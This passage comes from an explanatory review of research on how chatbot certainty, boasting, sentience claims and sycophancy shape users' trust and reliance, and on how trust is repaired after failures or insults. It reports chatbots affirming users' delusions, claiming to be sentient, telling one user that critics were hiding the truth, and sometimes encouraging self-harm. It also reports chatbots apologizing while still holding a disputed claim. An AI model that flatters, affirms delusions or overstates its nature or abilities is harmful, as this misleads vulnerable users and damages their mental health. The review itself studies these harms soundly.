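An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7 on average) than when it was low (5.6). In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people's average confidence in their final answers was 4.25 out of 5 when they saw no information about the LLM's uncertainty, and 4.09 when they saw a single uncertainty rating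 for the whole output. These differences are small, and confidence in one's own answer is not a measure of trust or reliance, but someone who feels sure after a conversation has less reason to check the answer with anyone else.

### Boasting is not the same as certainty

The experiments on certainty tested claims about a single answer, such as "This formula is correct." A boast such as "I do not make mistakes with numbers" covers every numerical answer the chatbot will ever give, which gives users a reason to stop checking altogether. Apart from certainty, boasting by LLMs has hardly been tested, and none of the experiments described here gave people identical LLM answers with and without a boast about the LLM's ability.

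The evidence on certainty is limited. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on how confidently AI systems express themselves, with an average of 151 participants. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) is more relevant to boasting because it examined how players react to learning that a game-playing AI has superhuman skill, but it used personas instead of human participants. Novice personas rated a blunt message from the AI higher for trust and fairness when they knew about its skill, while one expert persona objected that "it's one thing to be good at the game, another to be toxic." These responses suggest ideas for an experiment, which would still need to be run with people.

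The effects of certainty are therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting the effects of boasting, but the two could differ. People may recognize "no accountant understands numbers as I do" as bragging and become wary, but not notice the certainty in "this is clearly correct." Claims to be conscious or divine are even less comparable to expressions of certainty, because they are not mainly about accuracy.

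### What a boast could do to reliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often a system is right. A boast can upset this match even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly, and a user accepts 60% of its answers when it speaks plainly and 80% when it boasts. Suppose also that the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so the boast raises acceptance equally for both. The table shows what happens to 100 answers.

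| Answer | User's decision | Plain tone | Boastful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 42 | 56 |
| Correct | Rejects | 28 | 14 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 12 | 6 |

The boast leads the user to accept 14 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 30% either way (18 of 60 without the boast and 24 of 80 with it).

Whether the boast leaves the user better or worse off depends on the stakes. If accepting a correct answer benefits the user by *g* and accepting a wrong one harms them by *h*, both compared with rejecting the answer, the boast changes the total outcome by 14*g* − 6*h*. The user is worse off if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times the benefit from a correct one. For film recommendations, the harm and the benefit are probably similar, since a bad film wastes an evening and a good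 one improves it. For questions about medicine doses, accepting a correct answer may only save a call to a pharmacist, while accepting a wrong one could put the user in the hospital.

Whether more reliance improves accuracy also depends on how often the user would be right without the chatbot. By the formula for the rude flight adviser, raising reliance from 60% to 80% increases overall accuracy from 62% to 66% if the user would be right half the time alone, but lowers it from 78% to 74% if the user would be right 90% of the time. These figures treat all errors as equally serious.

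*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly describes people as deciding whether to rely on a model by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A boast makes the model seem more likely to be right and may make users less confident in their own answers, but it gives them no information about the stakes.

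The example may understate the harm of boasting because it assumes that the user accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, but people often notice some errors. If confident language makes errors harder to notice, as Park and colleagues' results suggest, a boast would increase acceptance more for wrong answers than for correct ones. The share of errors among accepted answers would then be higher than with the plain tone.

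### Visible errors and modesty

A boast has different consequences if the user later finds out that it was false. Suppose the chatbot from the spreadsheet example claims that it doesn't make mistakes with numbers, and the user then finds that it left out the last row. The user learns that this answer was wrong and that the chatbot's assurances are unreliable, which should make the user doubt its other confident answers too. If the chatbot had said that it wasn't sure about the range, the same mistake would have given the user less reason to doubt its other answers.

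Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) tested how confident errors affect trust, using a betting game in which people decided how far to trust an AI. A few errors that the AI made with high confidence were enough to damage trust, which then recovered very slowly. However, the AI expressed confidence in individual answers and didn't brag about its general ability, so the study didn't test self-praise.

Research on people has produced similar findings. According to Medical Xpress' *Bragging and modesty* (2018), psychologists at the University of Dayton repeated a 1982 study and again found that people respond better to boasts supported by evidence. People were most likeable when they called themselves average but the evidence showed they were excellent. The World Economic Forum's *Why bragging about being better than you are could be a big mistake* (2016) describes experiments in which 400 volunteers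 judged people by their claims about their test performance. When no evidence would be available, claiming to be better than others made people seem more competent but less moral.

This suggests that a chatbot's boasting encourages reliance most when users can't check its answers. A user may notice a wrong spreadsheet total within minutes, but may never learn that a chatbot misdescribed a historical event or a point of law, in which case the boast continues to encourage reliance.

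However, modesty doesn't always protect trust. *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating* (2025) reports three experiments in which people imagined service robots that performed imperfectly. People were more willing to keep using a robot that made self-enhancing jokes than one that made jokes at its own expense, partly because the self-enhancing robot seemed more expert. The experiments measured intentions in imagined situations, and a self-enhancing joke isn't quite a boast, but the results contradict the advice that a faulty machine should always be humble. Genç and colleagues' submissive chatbots seemed slightly more benevolent than the authoritative ones, but people did not trust them more.

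General warnings have a similar weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of LLMs lowered people's stated trust in LLMs as a source of health information, but did not significantly change how confident they were about deciding when to use one. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the LLM too much, and a warning that applies to every answer doesn't help them find the bad ones. Admitting a specific mistake seems more useful. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected itself kept more credibility than one corrected by a webpage or an expert.

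Modesty helps most when it is confined to wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI partner's contributions were wrong added hedges only to those. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones went from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant difference. For the chatbot that is right 70% of the time, these rates would reduce accepted errors from about 18 to 10 per 100 answers and accepted correct answers by only 3 or 4, a better balance than a uniform change in tone could produce.

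Real chatbots can't identify exactly which of their statements are wrong. When the AI in the same study selected what to hedge itself, it hedged 29 wrong contributions but also 13 correct ones, and the misplaced hedges made people doubt correct information. The hedges that LLMs add without prompting are even less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a user who double-checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors.

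## How claims of consciousness, divinity or special insight affect belief

Users can check a chatbot's boast about its arithmetic with a calculator, but they have no comparable test for its claims to be conscious or sacred, or to see a truth that everyone else has missed. Such claims can also affect beliefs about much more than the chatbot, because users who accept them may give its word more weight when it confirms their other suspicions.

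Suppose a man keeps seeing the number 417 on his receipts and asks a chatbot whether it could be a message. The chatbot replies that the pattern is real, and that it can see this because it has "woken up." He had half dismissed the idea, but now a second mind seems to have confirmed it. The next night he returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. Exchanges like these can grow into a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief together.

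How far an affirmation should move him depends on how often the chatbot affirms true ideas and how often it affirms false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, puts it this way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of an affirmation if the idea is true ÷ chance of an affirmation if it is false)

Say a user starts out giving an idea odds of 1 to 20 of being true, or just under 5%. If he thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to affirm a true idea as a false one, each affirmation doubles the odds. After five, they are 32 to 20, or about 62%. But if the chatbot would have affirmed the idea whether or not it was true, his odds should still be 1 to 20.

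| How likely an affirmation is if the idea is true | Ratio | Odds after five affirmations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as if it is false | 1 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Slightly more likely (95% against 90%) | 1.06 | 1.3 to 20 | 6% |
| Twice as likely | 2 | 32 to 20 | 62% |
| Three times as likely | 3 | 243 to 20 | 92% |

A grandiose claim could move a user from the third row to the fourth, because someone who would double the odds when an ordinary program agreed might triple them if they believed the program was conscious or divine. Five replies from one chatbot are also not independent opinions, since a chatbot that has agreed once will probably agree again in the same conversation. If the first reply justified doubling the odds and the other four only repeated it, the man's odds should be 2 to 20, or about 9%.

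A user can spiral into delusion without reasoning badly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She starts out undecided between two views, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices one of them, more often the one she currently finds likelier, and the chatbot replies with evidence. An impartial reply gives a true piece of evidence chosen at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view she just voiced, even if it is made up.

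True evidence favors the correct view 60% of the time, so each reply multiplies the simulated user's odds for the view it supports by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). To become 99% sure of the false view, she needs 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, she hardly ever became that sure within 100 rounds. She did so significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the simulated conversations when every reply was.

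Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A chatbot restricted to true evidence still misled some users by choosing which facts to report, for example by mentioning a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot but not a study that found no link between vaccines and autism. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to be misled, especially when it flattered them so often that they could easily tell. But a chatbot that flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies still raised their risk. Selected facts misled these informed users more than made-up evidence did, probably because the bias was harder to detect.

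The simulated user learns only from the chatbot, whereas the man with the receipts may have a friend who laughs at his theory. He also starts out believing it at far less than 50%, which lowers the rates in the model. The simulated chatbot never claims anything about itself. Still, real cases are consistent with the model's result that suspicion doesn't always protect people. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

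### Chat logs from 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined what people and chatbots wrote in such spirals. From September 2025 to January 2026, they collected logs through a survey of people who felt that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They advertised the survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports such people, passed on further logs with their consent. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not process and logs that showed no sign of delusion.

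This left 19 users, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One user accounted for 31% of the messages, and five contributed a single conversation each. Among the chats where the researchers could identify the model, most were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drafted 53 codes, or categories of message, and narrowed them down to 28, covering sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health and potential harm. An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, processed every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fit, from 0 to 10. A code was applied to a message if it scored at least seven, or nine for some codes. To check the LLM, human raters judged 560 messages, 20 for each code. The LLM's labels matched the majority of the raters 77.9% of the time, but its accuracy varied a lot between codes.

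| What the chatbot's message did | Average share of a user's chatbot messages | Messages flagged by the LLM in the check that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Raised metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

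The check was tiny, but it suggests that the figure for sentience claims is fairly reliable, while the figures for grand significance and abilities may be much too high. The sentience code includes "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen" as well as "I'm self-aware," so outright declarations of consciousness must have been rarer than 21.2%. Chatbots made statements covered by this code in all but one of the logs, and all 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient.

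Users and chatbots seem to have encouraged each other. The chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the three messages after a user treated it as a person, and 3.9 times as likely after a user expressed romantic interest.

Sentience claims were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through, and found that over 50% more messages followed a sentience claim than followed other chatbot messages. A conversation with 150 messages after its midpoint is longer than one with 100, so the result mostly shows that long conversations contain more of these claims. It does not establish that the claims kept users talking, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the claims could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

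The individual stories show how a belief about a chatbot can lead to other beliefs. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. Another came to regard a chatbot as omniscient and sacred. Several feared that a company would erase "their" conscious chatbot and invented rituals or coded messages to preserve it. One user who thought AI was sentient concluded that OpenAI was committing genocide, talked of killing its employees, and later died by suicide.

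Another user showed a chatbot articles that argued against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress." Such a reply can do more harm than plain agreement, because someone who accepts that the truth is being hidden will expect experts to deny it and so take evidence against the belief as further support for it.

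After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

The participants came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so these figures don't describe ordinary chatbot use. The researchers also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If such users had read just as many sentience claims, the claims would look much less dangerous.

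### Simulated spirals

Researchers can compare chatbots more fairly if the same simulated user talks to each one. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the LLM Kimi K2 play a trusting "seeker" who would not introduce delusional ideas but would willingly follow them. Its 14 opening messages covered topics such as vaccine conspiracies, signs hidden in everyday noise and whether being shut down "feels like anything" to a chatbot.

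The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with either ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. They tested each model on the ChatGPT website, where most people use it, and through the API, the programming interface most researchers use for tests. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help). They gave each instance of a behavior 1 to 3 points for strength, and the table shows the average points per reply.

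| Behavior | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-5, website | ChatGPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| Delusion reinforcement alone | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| All protective behaviors | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |

ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, but testing through the API exaggerated its advantage. ChatGPT-4o's harmful score was 6.5 times ChatGPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times on the website. Even on the website, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions at a rate equivalent to about one mild instance per reply. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it increasingly often as the conversation went on, when a real user would probably need it more.

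Results can also go out of date quickly. An earlier benchmark tested ChatGPT-5 through the same API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, they found much more protective behavior than harmful behavior.

Kirgis and colleagues did not grade claims of consciousness, and their graders often disagreed about individual behaviors. More importantly, the researchers told the simulated user to be easily led, so its growing conviction can't be used to estimate how many people would be convinced. The experiment measures how chatbots behave with a user who is willing to follow them.

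### Belief in a chatbot's mind

*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) notes that whether AI is or could be conscious is contentious. A chatbot's own testimony does little to settle the question, just as Grok's posts did little to explain "MechaHitler." LLMs learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so a model could produce "I am conscious" whether or not it was true, and a company could train it to deny being conscious in either case. As in the receipt example, neither the claim nor the denial should change a reader's belief much. Moore and colleagues code these claims as "misrepresents sentience," which assumes that they are false, but the number of claims is the same whether or not they are.

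People who call a chatbot conscious can also mean different things. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes attitudes ranging from pretence to ordinary belief and delusion. A user who writes "you're in a good mood today" may be playing along, as people do with a pet or a puppet. Researchers using a survey or coding scheme based only on wording can't reliably distinguish this user from one who is planning a wedding with the chatbot, as one of Moore and colleagues' participants was.

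A video lasting a few minutes can change what ordinary users believe about an LLM's mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports an experiment in which 470 US adults without specialist knowledge watched one of three videos or none. The videos presented LLMs as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that can connect with people. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

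| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings for thinking and feeling by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. But the emotional rating was still only 2.15, near the bottom of the scale. The video made people somewhat more open to the idea that LLMs have feelings, but it probably convinced few of them.

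In the video experiment, attributing more of a mind to LLMs did not make people trust them more. People trusted LLM output least after the companion video (4.31 out of 7) and most after the tool video (4.77). *Chatbots as social companions* cites earlier research with a different result, in which people trusted an AI agent more when they saw a more sophisticated mind in it.

Nine months later, a follow-up with 604 people found the same effect on beliefs and also tested how much people relied on an LLM's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from "Theta," a fictional LLM whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% without a video, a difference that was not statistically significant.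 The only notable effect was that viewers of the machine video agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Knowing how an LLM produces text may have helped them take contradictions seriously.

Answering questions with Theta's help also seems to have weakened the effect of the companion video. Among people who saw it, those who had already used Theta rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. Everyday use might similarly correct inflated beliefs, at least when the chatbot makes visible mistakes and says nothing about itself.

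These results suggest that people can attribute more of a mind to an LLM without relying on it more for facts. They may not apply to spirals, because a trivia question gives a user little reason to care whether the system has feelings, while a question about one's destiny or a dead relative might. The claim of consciousness also came from a video or, in the brain-activity experiment with the supposedly conscious "AICA-2," from the researchers, rather than from the chatbot itself. A more direct trial could give everyone the same advice from a chatbot that claims to be conscious, denies it or calls the question open, then measure what people believe about the chatbot and whether they follow its advice on an unrelated matter.

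Simulations offer some ideas for such a trial. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to play users with different characteristics. Relational needs such as attachment anxiety made simulated users attribute more of a mind to a chatbot, while the chatbot's social style made hardly any difference. Instructing the chatbot to be sycophantic mainly changed how much of a mind it attributed to itself. If this also happens in deployed chatbots, reducing sycophancy might also reduce grandiose claims. But the results depended on which LLM played the user, so experiments with people could easily turn out differently.

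### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

Chatbots could cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, strengthen unusual ideas that people already have, or merely supply the subject matter for delusions that would have developed anyway.

Technology has shaped the content of delusions before, without necessarily causing them. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine," with parts such as invisible wires connected to the bed. Radio and television later shaped delusions too, and chatbots clearly do so now. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports of harm, 102 of which involved delusions. The most common theme was belief in AI consciousness, with 47 cases, followed by religious themes, with 18. Few people would have had delusions about AI consciousness in 1990, but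 some of those who have them now might have had different delusions then.

The same reports offer some support for a larger role. In 44.9% of them, the person reporting suspected a first episode of mental illness, and in 11.4% they believed an existing illness had become worse. But these are suspicions rather than diagnoses, and an illness can begin during heavy chatbot use for other reasons. One case listed in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) is a 26-year-old woman whose first psychosis centered on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. Before it began, she had missed 36 hours of sleep and gone back to taking stimulants. The chatbot may have made things worse, but nobody can say whether she would have become ill without it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have not established a causal link.

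Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for influence in the order of the messages, using logs from the same 19 users. If chatbots only echo their users, a chatbot's delusional messages should not help predict what the user writes next, once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account. In the model that Mehta and colleagues built, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too, and this influence fades as the conversation continues:

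influence after n turns = initial strength × 0.5^(n ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half the influence to disappear. The table's last column shows how much each kind of influence multiplied the odds of a delusional message, averaged over the logs and including the built-up effects of many messages.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on the odds |
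|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. After three turns, only about 0.06 of the initial 5.68 was left, compared with 0.10 of the chatbot's initial 1.25. On average, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest. A conversation that contains "I have awakened" makes more such claims likely, just as an angry conversation makes further angry replies likely. Starting a new chat should remove much of this influence. But one user kept pasting a message written by the chatbot into new conversations to restore its personality, which would have brought the influence back.

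The model fit the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This suggests that chatbots do more than supply content, but it isn't proof. Something outside the conversation, such as a developing manic episode, could make a user write stranger messages and draw stranger replies from the chatbot. The labeling could also have created some of the apparent influence. The LLM that labeled each message was also given the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made an ambiguous user message look delusional too. Human raters confirmed only about two-thirds of the user messages it had flagged.

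Amplification is the best supported of the three possibilities. It fits both the message patterns and the results of *AI Psychosis* (2026), in which delusion-related language increased over simulated conversations when the user had a history of such language. Amplification alone would be harmful. Mehta and colleagues point out that many people have mildly delusional ideas, which become a clinical problem when people grow more convinced of them, preoccupied with them and distressed. If a chatbot affirms a man's passing thought about receipts every night, that thought could take over his life. The evidence that chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual cases such as that of Torres, who had no history of mental illness.

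An experiment that deliberately reinforced people's delusions would be unethical, but changes to popular chatbots can partly substitute for one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it after about a week. Among the 185 reports, most of those that give a start date for the harm place it between April and September of that year. This timing is consistent with the idea that the chatbot's behavior contributed to the harm, but news coverage of such cases also surged that summer and may have led more people to recognize and report them. Health records would be better evidence because they could show whether first episodes of psychosis became more or less common as chatbots changed, even among patients who never blamed a chatbot.

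## How trust is lost and repaired

A wrong answer and an insult can both lower a user's trust in a chatbot, but they probably damage different kinds of trust. In a widely used model from organizational research, Mayer and colleagues (1995) separate beliefs about another person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is good will toward the person doing the trusting, and integrity is adherence to principles such as honesty and fairness. The table applies the model to the woman who asked a chatbot about her home-office deduction.

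| Kind of trust | What she believes about the chatbot | Reply that would damage the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It usually gets tax questions right. | The figure is wrong. |
| Good will | It is there to help her. | "Anyone who had bothered to read the form would know this." |
| Integrity | It is honest and treats her fairly. | It says that it checked this year's rules, but it didn't. |

A wrong figure mainly damages trust in the chatbot's ability, because honest and well-meaning advisers make mistakes too. An insult may damage trust in its good will and integrity, because it suggests contempt for the user and breaks an ordinary rule about how to treat people. But the insult isn't evidence about whether the figure is right, which helps explain how she could resent the chatbot and still use its answer. A false boast about its accuracy can damage trust in both its ability and its integrity.

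Many users don't think a chatbot has good or bad intentions. They can still ask whether the company built it to serve them, and an insult is some evidence that it didn't.

A student thesis, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, suggests that people distinguish between moral trust and trust in performance when they judge a machine. Participants played cooperative games with a Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating lowered moral trust more than bad play did, while bad play lowered trust in the robot's performance more. Cheating is different from insulting someone, so we can still only infer where insults fit in the model.

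### Breakdowns in customer service

Experiments on how people lose trust in chatbots have mostly studied chatbots that fail to help. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, gave 257 people three banking tasks each. About half got tasks that other people had rated as relatively complex, risky and personal, such as reporting an unknown transaction. The rest got simpler ones, such as asking about loan rates. The chatbot handled all three tasks for some participants but failed at one for the others, misunderstanding the question, asking them to rephrase it and then giving up. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they could depend on the chatbot in general.

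| When the breakdown happened | Overall trust, critical tasks | Overall trust, simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Chatbot breakdowns lowered users' overall trust, and later breakdowns lowered it more. How critical the task was made no significant difference. Følstad and colleagues had predicted that late breakdowns would hurt trust more because earlier successes raise expectations. But people who had a breakdown in the third task also rated the chatbot right afterwards, without seeing it succeed again, so their lower trust may partly reflect how recent the breakdown was. Asking everyone again a week later would help separate these explanations.

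Participants also rated their trust in the chatbot's help with each task. After a breakdown, average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.2, almost the lowest possible score, even though the chatbot had said "I am sorry" three times. After the next successful task, the averages were between 5.0 and 6.1, roughly the same as for people who had seen no breakdown. Mood also returned to about its starting level.

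Følstad and colleagues call this a bounce-back effect, but each rating was for a different task. Someone who got no help with an unknown transaction had little reason to distrust a good answer about car insurance, and the researchers did not ask about the transaction again. The result better supports the idea that distrust of one answer doesn't spread to the next than the idea that people forgive a failure. Overall trust recovered only partly. When the chatbot failed at the first task and succeeded at the next two, people's final trust was nearly a point lower than that of people who saw no failure.

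In *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*, Law, van As and Følstad report similar results from 251 people who used another version of the banking chatbot. The chatbot either made no mistake, misunderstood a request but answered once the user rephrased it, or never answered. Trust in the chatbot during the affected task was lowest when it never answered, but the loss did not carry over to the next task. Giving the chatbot a human name, a portrait and a chatty style did not change how far trust fell.

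The failures in both experiments wasted a few minutes of people's time and were not personal. Trust in a chatbot's good will may recover more slowly after an insult, because good answers afterwards are evidence of competence but not of respect. Neither experiment tested this.

### Apology, denial, explanation, promise and compensation

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as anything a system does to raise a person's trust after lowering it. The table shows how a chatbot could use five common strategies after insulting the taxpayer.

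| Strategy | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry. That remark was disrespectful." |
| Denial | "I didn't insult you. You misread me." |
| Explanation | "I copied the sarcastic tone of the forum post you pasted in." |
| Promise | "I won't talk to you like that again." |
| Compensation | "Your next month is free." |

Research on trust between people suggests that the best way to repair it depends on whether competence or integrity is in doubt. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules well enough, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. One explanation is that people accept that a competent person can make a mistake, but see a single dishonest act as a sign of bad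 character, so admitting to one does more damage. However, an apology worked better if evidence of guilt emerged later.

This exception matters for chatbots because an insult stays on the screen. A chatbot that denied making it would add an obvious falsehood to the insult.

Esterwood and Robert (2021) cite robot studies in which apologies also worked better after failures of ability, and denials after failures of integrity. In the thesis experiment with Pepper, however, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whether the robot had cheated or just played badly. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair.

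An explanation can repair less trust if it reveals that the offense was deliberate. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a virtual human or robot guided participants and was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, it said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired trust in its ability, good will and integrity, but explaining the choice repaired only trust in its ability. This suggests that a company can win back more trust by calling an insult a malfunction, as Google did with Gemini's "non-sensical" message, than by admitting that it told the chatbot to be edgy. Companies therefore have a reason to blame a malfunction even when there was none.

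Promises are risky because the system may break them. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that only gave a general apology. An LLM can't reliably promise politeness because it can't guarantee what it will write later, and a new chat may not include the promise. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which compensation alone could satisfy people more at first, but an apology that acknowledged and explained the problem did more for trust and willingness to return.

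Attempts to repair trust also lose their effect when failures continue. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologized, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored trust.

A 2022 review by the same two researchers found no consistent pattern in the effects of trust repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes their later meta-analysis, which combined 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants and compared each strategy with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant but, according to Esterwood, "so small that it's not practically meaningful." Psychologists often call a difference of 0.2 standard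 deviations small. If repair had an effect of that size, about 58% of people who received it would trust the robot more than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if repair had no effect.

Fixing a problem may help repair trust more than talking about it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an expert chatbot or a webpage corrected the claim. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when the expert did and 4.76 when the webpage did, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. But every group saw a correction, so the experiment doesn't show that self-correction raises trust. People who never learned of the error might have trusted Drew just as much.

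*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* also cites robot research in which real improvement raised trust above its original level. Improvement is harder to demonstrate after an insult than after a factual error. A chatbot can correct a wrong figure, but it can only retract an insult, and the user will need many civil replies to see that its behavior has changed.

### Apologies from LLMs

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies in three imagined conversations. The chatbot had invented a source, got a reservation time wrong, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who had said she liked problem-solving and teamwork. It offered a bare "I'm sorry," an explanation or an expression of sympathy, then fixed the problem in the same way each time. Overall, people preferred explanations and liked the bare apology least, but after the stereotyped career advice they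 preferred sympathy. Some felt that blaming biased training data was an excuse.

The career advice is the closest of the three mistakes to an insult, because it relied on assumptions about Alice based on her sex. People disagreed about how bad it was, with 40% calling it a minor error and 19% a major one. The experiment shows which apologies people like, but not whether any of them restores trust, because nobody saw a response that fixed the problem without apologizing.

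In practice, LLMs often apologize while maintaining the claim that a user has disputed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined LLM replies to such disputes. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those still maintained the claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. LLMs apologized in 42.4% of replies to strong challenges and 22.5% of replies to mild ones. Maintaining a claim is right if the user is mistaken, but then the LLM has no error to apologize for. Users who notice this pattern have good reason to ignore LLM apologies.

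Developers could encourage empty apologies by rewarding replies that merely sound contrite. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, gave an LLM instructions on how to recover from errors in a suitable tone, such as a warm one for emotional support. Other LLMs scored its recoveries at 76.7%, compared with 48.9% without the instructions. No people took part in the study. The researchers told the LLM that its answers were wrong whether or not they were, so some of the high-scoring replies may have been apologies for correct answers.

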